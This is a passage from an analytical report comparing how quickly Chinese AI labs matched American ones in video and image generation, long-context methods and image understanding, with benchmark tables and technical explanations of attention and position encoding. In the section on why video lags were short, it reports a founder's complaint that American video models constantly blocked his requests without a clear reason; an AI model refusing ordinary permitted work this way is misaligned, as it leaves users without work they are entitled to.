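| Kling 4.0 (Kuaishou) | October 2026 | 30 seconds | 4K announced |

By late 2026, the leading Chinese models made clips three times as long as Google's. No Chinese model in the table and no American product had matched the one-minute clips OpenAI showed in February 2024.

### Video with sound

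Early video generators produced silent clips. In May 2025, Google's Veo 3 generated speech and sound effects together with the picture. Alibaba's Wan 2.5 did the same in late September, about four months later.

*VABench* (2026), an independent academic benchmark for video with sound, scored Veo 3 at 2.55 for speech clarity, Wan 2.5 at 2.40 and OpenAI's Sora 2 at 2.37. For artistry in clips made from text, Wan 2.5 scored 3.84 and Veo 3 scored 3.83. Older Chinese models with a soundtrack added by a separate system scored only 1.9–2.2 for speech clarity, so generating sound and picture together was a real improvement. Ordinary users saw a larger gap between Chinese and US models, with Veo 3.1 first and Wan 2.5, the best Chinese model, tenth on Arena's text-to-video ranking in February 2026, according to OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena*.

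### Sora 2, Seedance 2.0 and the studios

OpenAI released Sora 2, its first video model with built-in sound, on 30 September 2025. ByteDance released Seedance 2.0 in China in February 2026. It accepts text, images, video and audio as input and produces sound and picture in a single system, according to *Seedance 2.0*, ByteDance's paper on the model.

By June, Seedance 2.0 was well ahead of Sora 2 on two independent rankings. In both, people watch two clips made from the same prompt, without being told which models made them, and vote for the one they prefer. The votes are converted into Elo ratings, in which, as on CAISI's ability scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of winning. The Artificial Analysis figures below come from its *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, and the Arena figures come from Agentpedia, a website that copied Arena's scores on 10 June.

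| Model | Developer | Artificial Analysis | Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Omni Flash | Google | | 1527 (preliminary) |
| Seedance 2.0 | ByteDance | 1211 | 1466 |
| HappyHorse 1.0 | Alibaba | 1211 | 1437 |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | Kuaishou | 1099 | |
| Veo 3.1 | Google | 1094 | 1369 |
| Vidu Q3 Pro | Shengshu | 1079 | |
| Sora 2 Pro | OpenAI | 1072 | 1365 |

The two sites' ratings are not on a common scale, but the gaps between models can be compared. Seedance 2.0 led Veo 3.1 by 117 points on Artificial Analysis and 97 on Arena, so voters preferred Seedance's clip about two times out of three.

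Two other Chinese models caught up with Sora 2 before Seedance 2.0 did. Vidu Q3 Pro, released in January 2026, matched Sora 2 Pro on Artificial Analysis, within the margin of error. Kling 3.0, which Kuaishou launched on 4 February, scored higher than Sora 2 Pro. Chinese labs therefore took three to four months to match Sora 2's score and about four and a half months to beat it by a much clearer margin with Seedance 2.0.

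People outside China had to wait longer for Seedance 2.0. Users quickly made clips with characters from Marvel films and *South Park*, and Disney demanded that ByteDance stop the model from generating its characters. ByteDance promised stronger safeguards. RCTV's *ai video landscape 2026* reports that ByteDance paused the API's worldwide launch in late February after action by the film industry. The model reached the international market in April, six to seven months after Sora 2's release. According to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, the version in ByteDance's video editor, CapCut, blocked uploaded images of real faces and copyrighted characters. In October, ByteDance still did not offer the API in the United States. Hollywood had made similar complaints about OpenAI's Sora 2 the previous autumn.

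OpenAI closed the Sora app on 26 April 2026 and the API on 24 September. Pinggy found no direct replacement among OpenAI's products.

### The ranking in late 2026

Google replaced OpenAI as the main American competitor. It announced Gemini Omni Flash on 19 May, and the model entered Arena in first place, 61 points above Seedance 2.0. Its score was based on about 2,600 votes, compared with 34,000 for Seedance 2.0.

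Three strong Chinese models followed within three months. MiniMax's H3 and ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 came out on 31 July, and Alibaba's Wan 3.0 entered testing on 6 August. In mid-October, Pinggy copied these scores from Artificial Analysis's text-to-video ranking with sound:

| Model | Country | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Wan 3.0 | China | 1156 |
| Seedance 2.5 | China | 1143 |
| MiniMax H3 | China | 1137 |
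| Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 | US | 1113 |
| Kling 3.0 | China | 1000 (fixed) |
| Veo 3.1 | US | 965 |

Wan 3.0's 43-point lead over Google's model was small, equivalent to winning 56% of comparisons. Artificial Analysis had rebuilt the ranking since June, so the scores in the two tables can't be compared directly. Even the order of unchanged models can shift when the prompts and voters change. Veo 3.1 was level with Kling 3.0 on the June version and 35 points behind it on the October one.

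The leading models were even closer at animating a given picture. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1* listed seven models in a virtual tie in late October, including MiniMax H3, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 and FLUX 3 Max, from the German company Black Forest Labs. On the version without sound, Gemini Omni Flash was first with 1368 points, and MiniMax H3 led the open-weight models with 1356. Chinese companies therefore clearly had more strong models, but their best model was only slightly better than Google's, and not at every task.

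A University of Hong Kong test found a wider gap because it used older American models. Seedance 2.0 Pro scored 3.84 out of 5 for video quality, compared with 3.47 for Veo 3.1 and 3.27 for Sora 2 Pro, according to 72news.ru's *Китайская нейросеть обошла американских конкурентов по качеству видео* (2026). The reported scores did not include Google's Gemini Omni Flash, which had been available for months when the results came out in October.

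Kling 4.0 arrived on 15 October. Early comparisons put it in the same class as Wan 3.0 and Seedance 2.5 but not clearly ahead (gen-ai.news, *Kling AI drops version 4.0 with stereo audio, multilingual lip sync*, 2026). By 13 November, an open-weight model was among the top three on Artificial Analysis (Sutter, *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026*, 2026). The best open-weight model later that month was MiniMax H3, with 1159 points on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*. H3's licence excludes users in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Alibaba, by contrast, has stopped publishing Wan's weights after version 2.2.

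### Images

In March 2025, OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o, which could then follow detailed instructions, write legible text inside a picture and edit an image in conversation. ByteDance followed in April with Seedream 3.0, which generated images from text. Alibaba released Qwen-Image with open weights in August and added an editing version soon after. Late that month, Google released Nano Banana, an image model known for consistent editing. ByteDance followed two weeks later with Seedream 4.0, which also combined generation and editing, and Tencent published HunyuanImage 3.0 at the end of September.

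Despite the quick Chinese releases, American and German companies held the top six places on Arena's text-to-image ranking in February 2026. OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 led with 1248 points, followed by two versions of Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image. The sixth-place model had 1166 points, so the best Chinese model was at least 82 points behind the leader and would have lost at least 61% of direct comparisons with it.

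Kuaishou released Kling Image 4.0 on 17 November 2026. *可灵AI发布全新Kling Image 4.0，AA榜单排名超越Nano Banana* (杨, 2026) reports that it placed sixth on Artificial Analysis's image ranking, ahead of Nano Banana. Sixth place is respectable but short of the lead that Chinese companies had in video, and Google had first released Nano Banana 15 months earlier.

### Why the video lags were short

Four explanations are common, and they account for different parts of the record.

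The first Chinese responses to Sora came quickly because its architecture had been published. Open-Sora and Vidu both had working systems within three months of OpenAI's demonstration. *Generative Models* (2026) reports that diffusion transformers have since become one of the dominant designs for images and video. But publication can't explain why Chinese video models later moved ahead, since American companies could read the same papers. The explanation should also apply at least as well to images, for which Peebles and Xie developed the design, yet American companies kept their lead there.

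Kling reached the public before Sora because OpenAI delayed Sora's release. Had OpenAI released Sora on the day it was shown, Kling would have been almost four months behind. The American companies released Veo 3 and Sora 2 at or near their announcements, and Chinese models again reached the public after their American counterparts. These dates don't show whether OpenAI waited because of safety concerns, the cost of running Sora or some other problem.

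Caution may also limit what a released model will generate. Ben Chiang, whose start-up makes animation with AI, complained that American models constantly blocked his requests without a clear reason, according to LiFO's *Γιατί οι κινεζικές εταιρείες AI προηγούνται στη δημιουργία βίντεο*. Such refusals are a reason to buy a Chinese product, but they don't explain why voters preferred Chinese clips when both models had produced one. Not all Chinese models are lax. In the Hong Kong test, MiniMax's Hailuo 2.3 came first for safety and ninth for quality, while Seedance 2.0 Pro came first for quality and sixth for safety, the Russian business site Инк reported.

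The most popular explanation for the Chinese lead in video generation is access to short videos. ByteDance and Kuaishou run huge short-video platforms, and most American labs have nothing similar. The exception is Google, which owns YouTube and is the American company that has stayed competitive. The explanation also fits Chinese companies' weak position in image generation, where a video library helps less. A platform's data may help a great deal, but it isn't necessary for reaching the top. MiniMax, Shengshu and Black Forest Labs have no such platform, and Alibaba, whose Wan 3.0 led the text-to-video ranking in October, owns the streaming service Youku but no short-video platform on the scale of TikTok.

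There is little evidence on whether video models also need less computing power. They are smaller than the largest language models. MiniMax H3 has 33 billion parameters, which take up about 66 gigabytes at two bytes each, while the language model Kimi K3 takes up 1.56 terabytes. HunyuanVideo 1.5 can make a clip in 75 seconds on a single consumer graphics card. But these figures are about running a model, and training one could still take a lot of computing power because video contains so much data. OpenAI did not disclose Sora's training costs, and ByteDance has not disclosed Seedance 2.0's size.

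OpenAI's exit suggests that the outcome also depended on how much each company wanted to win. Kuaishou and ByteDance can use a video generator in their main business, while OpenAI evidently had better uses for its staff and chips.

### The three lags

All figures are lags in months. Vidu is the Chinese match for Sora's demonstration, and Kling is the match for its public release. Wan 2.5 is the match for Veo 3. For Sora 2, the range runs from Vidu Q3 Pro's tie to Seedance 2.0's release in China. Seedance 2.5 and MiniMax H3 give only an upper limit on the lag behind Gemini Omni Flash, because even Seedance 2.0 was about level with it on Artificial Analysis's October ranking. For GPT-4o, the shorter figure is for Seedream 3.0 and the longer one is for Qwen-Image.

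| US system | Demonstration lag | Access lag | Score lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora | About 2.5 | −6 to −4.5 | Unclear; outsiders could not test Sora until December 2024 |
| Veo 3 | About 4 | About 4 | About 4 for artistry; longer for speech clarity |
| Sora 2 | 3–4.5 | 3–4.5 | 3–4.5 |
| Gemini Omni Flash | At most 2.4 | At most 2.4 | At most 2.4 |
| GPT-4o images | 1–4 | 1–4 | Unclear |
| Nano Banana | About 0.5 | About 0.5 | Unclear |

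## Long context

A model's context window is the most text it can work with at once, counted in tokens, including the user's request, any attached documents, the earlier conversation and the model's own answer. On 15 February 2024, Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro with a window of one million tokens. Moonshot claimed a similar length a month later. Chinese labs quickly matched the context lengths that American labs advertised, but often took longer to match how well American models used long texts.

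### Why length is expensive

Each attention layer of a transformer calculates three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies each token's query with the key of every earlier token to get scores, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average the values. As with the patches in a video, the work grows with the square of the length. A text of *n* tokens needs about *n*²/2 comparisons, or 5 billion for 100,000 tokens and 500 billion for a million.

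Memory grows more slowly, but it is often the tighter limit. The model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. Take a model with 80 layers and 8 key-value heads (parallel sets of keys and values), where each key or value has 128 numbers of 2 bytes each. One token then takes up

80 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 (key and value) × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes

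or about 0.33 MB. A million tokens need about 330 GB, more than four 80-gigabyte chips can hold, and that is for one conversation and leaves no room for the model's weights.

### The advertised lengths

| Date | Model | Advertised window | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Claude | 100,000 tokens | Businesses; the public from July |
| October 2023 | Kimi | 200,000 Chinese characters | Testers; the public from November |
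| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 128,000 tokens | Paying developers |
| November 2023 | Claude 2.1 | 200,000 tokens | Customers of the API and chatbot |
| February 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 million tokens | Selected testers; developers generally from April |
| March 2024 | Kimi | 2 million Chinese characters | Invited users |
| June 2024 | GLM-4-9B | 1 million tokens | Anyone (open weights) |
| January 2025 | MiniMax-01 | Up to 4 million tokens | Anyone (open weights) |
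| January 2025 | Qwen2.5-1M | 1 million tokens | Anyone (open weights) |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 | 1 million tokens | Anyone (open weights) |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 1 million tokens | The public; weights followed |

Anthropic's *Introducing 100K Context Windows* (2023) announced an increase in Claude's context window from 9,000 tokens to 100,000, or around 75,000 English words. Willison (2023) reported in *claude.ai* using the longer window on Anthropic's website in July. OpenAI then took the lead with GPT-4 Turbo, and Anthropic regained it on 21 November with Claude 2.1 (*Introducing Claude 2.1*, 2023).

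Moonshot's context-length figures are hard to compare with other labs' because it counted in Chinese characters rather than tokens. besthub.dev's *How Moonshot's Kimi Model Beats Big‑Tech LLMs with 200k‑Token Context* equates Moonshot's 128,000-token model with 200,000 characters, or 1.56 characters per token. The article also reports a measured 1.42 characters per token on one 2,200-character prompt. The same prompt took 2,922 tokens in GPT-3.5, which splits Chinese text into smaller pieces. Kimi's first window was therefore about as long as GPT-4 Turbo's, despite the "200k-token" in the article's title, and Moonshot announced it a month earlier. According to *Kimi (chatbot)*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, Moonshot opened Kimi to the public on 16 November 2023 with a window of 128,000 tokens.

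At the same rates, the two million characters Moonshot announced in March 2024 come to 1.3 or 1.4 million of its tokens. Pandaily's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi Supports 2 Million Characters Input* dates the announcement to 18 March, but only invited users could try the longer input, according to BTW Media's *AI Moonshot states breakthrough in expanded Chinese character*. TechNode's *Moonshot AI's chatbot on course to catch Baidu's Ernie Bot* (2024) reports that Alibaba responded with a free feature for documents of up to 10 million characters. A document feature doesn't necessarily need a context window that long, because the software can search the file and pass only the relevant passages to the model.

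Moonshot's later models had much shorter windows than the version it tested privately in 2024, so that test was evidently weak evidence of what the company could afford to offer everyone. Kimi K2 came out in July 2025 with a window of 128,000 tokens, and a September update raised this to 256,000, according to Willison's *Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905* (2025). Moonshot reached a million tokens with Kimi K3, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). That was 28 months after it announced a window of two million characters.

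By September 2026, context window size no longer distinguished models from one another. IntuitionLabs' *Kimi K3 Long-Context Evaluation* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba all had models with windows of about a million tokens. Alibaba also offered Qwen-Long, a specialised model with a 10-million-token window.

### Stretching the position encoding

A transformer needs a way to represent the order of its tokens. Most models use rotary position encoding, which rotates pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position. Only the difference between two tokens' angles affects their attention score, so the score reflects how far apart they are. The pairs rotate at different speeds. With 128 numbers per head and the original settings, the fastest turns one radian per token and the slowest takes about 54,000 tokens to complete a circle.

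If a lab trains such a model on texts of 8,000 tokens, the slowest pair covers only 15% of its circle. At 32,000 tokens it reaches 59%, which includes angles that never occurred in training. Dividing every position by four brings the angles back into the range used in training, but the fastest pair then turns only a quarter of a radian per token, which makes neighbouring words harder to tell apart.

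YaRN, a method published in 2023, avoids most of this damage by treating the pairs differently.

1. Pairs that complete many circles within the training length keep their normal speed.
2. Pairs that complete less than one circle slow down by the full stretch factor, four in this example.
3. Pairs in between slow down by an intermediate amount.
4. A small correction sharpens the attention weights, which would otherwise spread too thinly over the longer text.

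A short round of extra training is then enough, which takes much less compute than training at full length from the start. But stretching a window doesn't guarantee that the model can use it. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, which had been trained on 32,000 tokens and stretched to 128,000. Its score fell from 94% at 32,000 tokens to 54% at 128,000. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which had been trained at full length, still fell to 67%.

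### Splitting a text across chips

Ring attention, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley published in October 2023, deals with the memory limit by splitting the text across many chips. Each chip calculates the queries, keys and values for its stretch of the text. It computes the attention between these queries and keys, then passes the keys and values to the next chip in the ring and receives another set from the chip behind. Each chip keeps running totals, so it can discard a set after using it. After one full circuit, the chips have compared every query with all the relevant keys, and the result is the same as if a single chip had done the work.

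Splitting the example's 330 GB cache across 16 chips puts about 21 GB on each. Ring attention makes long texts possible this way, but it doesn't reduce the total computation or make a model good at using long texts. Hsieh and colleagues also tested LWM, a small American model trained with ring attention on texts of up to a million tokens, and it failed their standard even at 4,000 tokens.

### Attending to less of the text

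Sparse attention reduces computation by comparing each token with only part of the text. In February 2025, DeepSeek and Moonshot published different versions within days of each other. DeepSeek's NSA applies attention in parallel to summaries of blocks of text, a few selected blocks in full, and the most recent tokens, and learns how to combine the three results. Moonshot's MoBA averages the keys in each block and compares a token's query with these averages, then applies normal attention to the best-matching blocks.

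DeepSeek later developed DSA, which selects individual entries instead of whole blocks. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's report on its V4 models, describes a version that compresses the text first.

1. The model merges the keys and values of every few tokens into one entry, using weights it has learned.
2. A small network called an indexer scores each entry *s* for the current token: score = Σ *w*ₕ · max(0, *q*ₕ · *K*ₛ). Here *q*ₕ is the query of indexer head *h*, *K*ₛ is the entry's key, and *w*ₕ is the head's weight.
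3. The model keeps the entries with the highest scores and applies normal attention to them, along with the uncompressed keys and values of the most recent tokens.

Suppose the indexer has two heads with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and an entry's products with the heads' queries are 2 and −1. The negative product counts as zero, so the entry's score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2.

Other layers in V4 compress the text much more heavily and then attend to all of the compressed entries. In the smaller V4-Flash, 21 layers select the top 512 entries and 20 layers read a cache compressed 128 to 1, according to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026). At that ratio, a million tokens become about 7,800 entries.

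DeepSeek says that at a million tokens, V4's cache is about 2% of the size it would be in a common design with 8 key-value heads of size 128. In the worked example, that would mean about 7 GB instead of 330 GB. At the same length, V4-Pro needs 27% as much computation per token as DeepSeek-V3.2. The computation still grows with length because the indexer scans all the compressed entries, but each scan takes little computation.

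Moonshot took another approach with Kimi K3, which uses Kimi Delta Attention in 69 of its 93 layers. These layers keep a fixed-size summary instead of a growing cache. For each new token, the layer looks up what the summary holds under that token's key and adds the difference between that and the new value. If the summary returns 3 and the new value is 5, the layer adds 2. Old information also fades at rates the model controls. A fixed-size summary can't hold every detail of a million tokens, which is presumably why the other 24 layers still use full attention. K3 has no separate position encoding that would need to be stretched for longer contexts.

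Moonshot published its Kimi Delta Attention method, so other developers can copy it. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that switching to this method from the closest alternative raised mathematics scores by two to six points in trial models.

Google shared much less about Gemini 1.5. Its technical report described the model as a mixture-of-experts transformer, meaning that only part of the network works on each token, and reported results on texts of up to 10 million tokens. It left out the attention method, how the model tracked token positions and the number of parameters. Rivals learned that a context of a million tokens was achievable, and they could already build on YaRN and ring attention.

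### How much of the window is usable

Companies first supported their long-context claims with needle-in-a-haystack tests, in which the model has to find one planted sentence in a long text. Moonshot reported that Kimi found every needle at lengths from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens, according to the blog post *我们需要的是更长的上下文吗?* (2024). The test is easy because the question usually repeats the needle's wording and nothing else in the text resembles it.

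Hsieh and colleagues at Nvidia built RULER to be harder. Its 13 tasks include finding several needles among decoys, following a chain of variables that refer to one another, picking out the most frequent words, and answering questions from documents padded with irrelevant ones. They tested models on 500 examples of each task at each of six lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. They defined a model's effective length as the longest at which it scored above 85.6%, which the small, older model Llama 2 7B scored at 4,000 tokens.

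| Model | Advertised length | Effective length | Score at 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (US) | 1 million | Over 128,000 | 94.4% |
| GPT-4 (US) | 128,000 | 64,000 | 81.2% |
| GLM-4-9B (China) | 1 million | 64,000 | 83.1% |
| Yi-34B (China) | 200,000 | 32,000 | 77.3% |
| Qwen2-72B (China) | 128,000 | 32,000 | 53.7% |

GLM-4-9B had the same advertised context length as Gemini 1.5 Pro less than four months after Google's announcement, but its usable length only matched GPT-4's. That was still impressive for a model with 9 billion parameters, because larger models generally did better on RULER. When Yi-34B made mistakes, it often returned a nearby decoy instead of the right needle. At 128,000 tokens, more than 80% of its output on one word-counting task was copied from the example in the prompt. RULER's tasks are artificial, and Hsieh and colleagues couldn't confirm that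 scores on them predict performance on real documents.

The gap in usable context length was still large at the start of 2026. In MRCR, a test from OpenAI, a model must give the answer to a particular one of several nearly identical requests hidden in a long conversation. In January, Wizwand's *Long Context on MRCR* listed Gemini 3 Pro at 89.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 at 55.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 55.4 and Kimi K2 Thinking at 44.2. DeepSeek was level with one of Anthropic's models but far behind Google's. But Wizwand only collects scores, and *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) warns against comparing MRCR results from different sources, partly because the settings differ. The number of hidden requests, or needles, also greatly affects scores. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 scored nearly 100% with four needles but 77% with eight, at lengths between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens.

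DeepSeek avoided part of this problem in April by testing the American models itself at a million tokens. CorpusQA, the other test in the table, consists of questions about a large collection of documents.

| Model | MRCR | CorpusQA |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.9 | 71.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 83.5 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.3 | 53.8 |

On these figures, DeepSeek had passed Google but not Anthropic at the length Google pioneered. DeepSeek chose and ran these tests itself, and it left out GPT-5.4 because OpenAI's API failed on many of its requests. Much of V4 Pro's ability came from reasoning before it answered, and its MRCR score dropped to 44.7 without it.

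### Reasoning over long documents

Chinese models do better on AA-LCR, an independent test in which models must draw conclusions from several long documents. Artificial Analysis (2025) designed it to resemble office work rather than a search for planted facts. In July 2026, Kimi K3 scored 74.7, GPT-5.5 74.3, GLM-5.2 71.3 and Claude Fable 5 70.0. Moonshot chose which rivals to include, but Artificial Analysis measured the scores. Later in the year, the top three on *AA-LCR v1.1* were Kimi K3 at 88.7%, Step 5 Preview at 88.3% and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 86.3%. K3's two scores are so far apart that the method or scoring must have changed, so results from the two dates can't be compared.

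The lead has two caveats. AA-LCR uses about 100,000 tokens per question, a tenth of the context length these models advertise, and its 100 questions are public. When the data company Mercor ran these questions, the best score was 82.8% (*Long Context Reasoning (AA-LCR)*). When it added 89 tasks of its own, the best score was 74.4% (*Long Context Reasoning (AA-LCR) Extended*). The drop could mean that the new tasks are harder or that developers trained towards the public ones. On a newer test with medical records, OpenAI models hold the top three places for accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis.

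There is little evidence of how well Kimi K3 performs at its full context length. IntuitionLabs found no published needle, RULER or MRCR result for it by September 2026. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) adds that Moonshot's report gives benchmark scores but no measurements of whether the attention mechanism works as intended at a million tokens. K3 may not always need the full window, since on BrowseComp, a web research test, it scored 90.4% with the full window and 91.2% when the software condensed the conversation after 300,000 tokens.

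### The three lags

All figures are in months. Kimi's first version is the Chinese match for Claude's 100,000 tokens and for GPT-4 Turbo, and its two-million-character version is the match for Gemini's announcement. For public access to a million tokens, the shorter figure is for GLM-4-9B and the longer one is for MiniMax-01, a much larger model. The score lag for GPT-4 Turbo uses GLM-4-9B's effective length on RULER. The last row counts Kimi K3 as the match for GPT-5.5 on AA-LCR, though a Chinese model missing from Moonshot's comparison could have matched it earlier.

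| US system | Demonstration lag | Access lag | Score lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, 100,000 tokens | 5 | 4 | No common test |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 128,000 tokens | −1 | Under 1 | 7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, 1 million tokens | 1 | 2–9 | No independent test at that length |
| GPT-5.5, reasoning over 100,000 tokens | At most 3 | At most 3 | At most 3 |

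## Image understanding and real-time voice after GPT-4V and GPT-4o

OpenAI demonstrated in March 2023 that GPT-4 could answer questions about pictures, and released the feature, GPT-4V, to paying ChatGPT users that September. By their developers' own scores, Chinese models caught up within about four months at reading documents and within 11 months on college-level questions. In May 2024, OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o, which could also hold a spoken conversation with very little delay. Most paying users did not get the new voice mode until September, and an open-weight Chinese model of the same kind followed a month later.

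### How a language model takes in a picture

OpenAI has not published GPT-4V's design, but most published designs have the same three parts. *How Far Are We to GPT-4V?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical example, InternVL 1.5, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Chinese AI company SenseTime and several universities.

1. An image encoder divides the picture into small patches and turns each one into a list of numbers that describes what it shows.
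2. A connector, which is a small network, converts these lists into the form that the language model uses for words.
3. The language model reads the converted patches and the user's question as one sequence and writes an answer.

Small print is only legible at high resolution, so InternVL 1.5 cuts a large picture into tiles of 448 × 448 pixels. The encoder produces 1,024 patches per tile, and the model merges every four into one token, leaving 256. For example, it resizes a picture of 800 × 1,300 pixels to 896 × 1,344, which makes six tiles, and adds a thumbnail of the whole picture. The language model then receives 7 × 256 = 1,792 tokens. With the maximum of 40 tiles plus the thumbnail, it receives 10,496.

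Chinese labs could build an image-understanding model largely from published parts. *CMMMU* (Zhang, Du et al., 2024) reports that Alibaba's first Qwen-VL started from a publicly available image encoder. The parts are also easy to swap. The InternVL team replaced the language model between versions, and the encoder still worked well. Labs could also train on GPT-4V's output. Some of the data used to fine-tune InternVL 1.5 consists of image descriptions written by GPT-4V.

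### From GPT-4V to GPT-4o

*MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known test of image understanding. It has 11,500 questions from college exams, quizzes and textbooks in 30 subjects, with pictures such as circuit diagrams, medical scans and sheet music. Final-year students with textbooks scored between 76% and 89% on the 900 validation questions. GPT-4 scored 35% without seeing the pictures. DocVQA is a simpler test with questions about scanned documents, and people score 98% on it.

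Yue and colleagues measured the MMMU scores of Qwen-VL and GPT-4V. The models' developers reported the other scores in the table. All scores are percentages, and the MMMU scores are for the validation questions.

| Model | Date | MMMU | DocVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | August 2023 | 35.9 | 65.1 |
| GPT-4V | September 2023 | 56.8 | 88.4 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | January 2024 | 51.4 | 93.1 |
| InternVL 1.5 | April 2024 | 45.2 | 90.9 |
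| SenseChat-Vision | April 2024 | 54.6 | |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 69.1 | 92.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | August 2024 | 64.5 | 96.5 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | December 2024 | 70.1 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | January 2025 | 70.2 | 96.4 |

Alibaba released Qwen-VL a month before the public could use GPT-4V, but Qwen-VL was not close to GPT-4V in quality. On MMMU, it scored only one point higher than GPT-4 did without the images. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen-VL*, the page published with the model's weights, compares it with other open and specialised models but not with GPT-4.

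Qwen-VL-Max was the first Chinese model in the table to match GPT-4V on documents. It scored slightly higher on DocVQA than GPT-4o, which OpenAI released almost four months later. Alibaba's launch post, *qwen vl*, claims parity with GPT-4V on several kinds of task, but Qwen-VL-Max was five points behind on MMMU. InternVL 1.5 beat GPT-4V on six of the seven tests that Chen and colleagues highlight but trailed it by almost 12 points on MMMU.

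Qwen2-VL-72B was the first Chinese model in the table to pass GPT-4V on MMMU, after 11 months. *Qwen2-VL* (2024) reports that the model could follow videos more than 20 minutes long. InternVL2.5 passed GPT-4o's launch score on MMMU in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o came out. It also roughly matched GPT-4o at answering questions about videos, scoring 72.1% against 71.9%, and Qwen2.5-VL reached 73.3% a month later, according to *Alibaba's Answer to DeepSeek*. By then, OpenAI's o1 had already moved the American frontier past GPT-4o, scoring 78% on MMMU in September 2024.

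### Tests in Chinese and in English

Models can rank differently depending on the language of the test. *OCRBench v2* (Fu, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models read text in pictures, using 10,000 public questions and 1,500 unpublished images. The table gives average scores out of 100. Scores can't be compared between languages because the English tests cover eight skills and the Chinese tests cover five.

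| Model | English, public | English, unpublished | Chinese, public | Chinese, unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (US) | 51.9 | 51.6 | 43.1 | 55.5 |
| GPT-4o (US) | 46.5 | 47.6 | 32.2 | 45.7 |
| InternVL3-14B (China) | 52.6 | 46.8 | 55.7 | 52.8 |
| Ovis2-8B (China) | 47.7 | 46.1 | 49.2 | 56.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (China) | 46.7 | 41.8 | 55.6 | 49.5 |
| GLM-4V-9B (China) | 42.6 | 37.1 | 36.6 | 51.7 |

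On the unpublished images, GPT-4o was ahead of all four Chinese models in English but behind all four in Chinese. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro led clearly in English and was about level with Ovis2, an Alibaba model, in Chinese. GPT-4o may have trailed in Chinese because OpenAI put less work into reading the language. The InternVL team, by contrast, had used software to label the text in a large collection of Chinese pictures for training.

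GLM-4V-9B came out in June 2024, less than a month after GPT-4o, so Chinese labs had almost no lag behind OpenAI at reading Chinese text. In English, InternVL3-14B was the first of these four models to come within a point of GPT-4o, 11 months after GPT-4o came out. The lag for Chinese labs in general was probably shorter, because the table contains only small models. The InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL families both had versions with more than 70 billion parameters.

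Some Chinese models compared better with GPT-4o on the public questions than on the unpublished images. In English, InternVL3-14B led GPT-4o by six points on the public questions but trailed it by one on the unpublished images. In Chinese, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's lead over GPT-4o shrank from 23 points to four. Fu and colleagues, some of whom work at ByteDance, consider the public and private results consistent. The broad pattern of strengths and weaknesses is similar in both, but the gap between Chinese and American models differs.

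High DocVQA scores are also weak evidence of how well a model reads documents that aren't neatly scanned. When Fu and colleagues rotated the DocVQA images, InternVL3-14B's score fell from 91% to 35%. GPT-4o also misread numbers in rotated pictures.

GPT-4V still led in Chinese at the start of 2024, though by a smaller margin. CMMMU, a Chinese counterpart of MMMU with 12,000 questions, gave it 43.7% and Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Plus 36.8%. Yi-VL-34B, from 01.AI, was 14 points behind GPT-4V on the MMMU test questions but only seven behind on CMMMU, which 01.AI staff helped write. Qwen-VL-Plus was about level with GPT-4V in art and the humanities, but 13 points behind in business. This suggests Chinese models had more trouble reasoning from tables and figures than recognising what was in a picture. GPT-4V also led Qwen-VL-Plus by 30.2% to 27.5% on *CMMU* (2024), a set of Chinese school questions. Alibaba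 claimed that its stronger Qwen-VL-Max beat GPT-4V at answering questions in Chinese.

### Image understanding in 2025 and 2026

Chinese developers have since reported much shorter lags. *InternVL3.5* (2025) claims slightly better results than GPT-5 on general image tasks, less than three weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5.

Moonshot's results for Kimi K3 suggest that the lag was still short in July 2026. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8, then seven weeks old, on all but five of the tests Moonshot published. Twelve of the published tests covered vision, so K3 must have won at least seven of those. The count doesn't show whether K3 beat the newer GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5 on any vision tests, because each of them matched or beat K3 on more than 12 tests overall.

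These are developers' own results on tests they selected. Scores on OCRBench v2 were lower for unpublished images than for public ones, which is a reason to expect independent testers to find longer lags.

### Why the older voice systems were slow

Before GPT-4o, voice assistants usually chained three models together. One turned speech into text, a language model wrote a reply, and another model read it aloud. The delays add up:

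total delay = wait for the end of the turn + transcription + reply + speech synthesis

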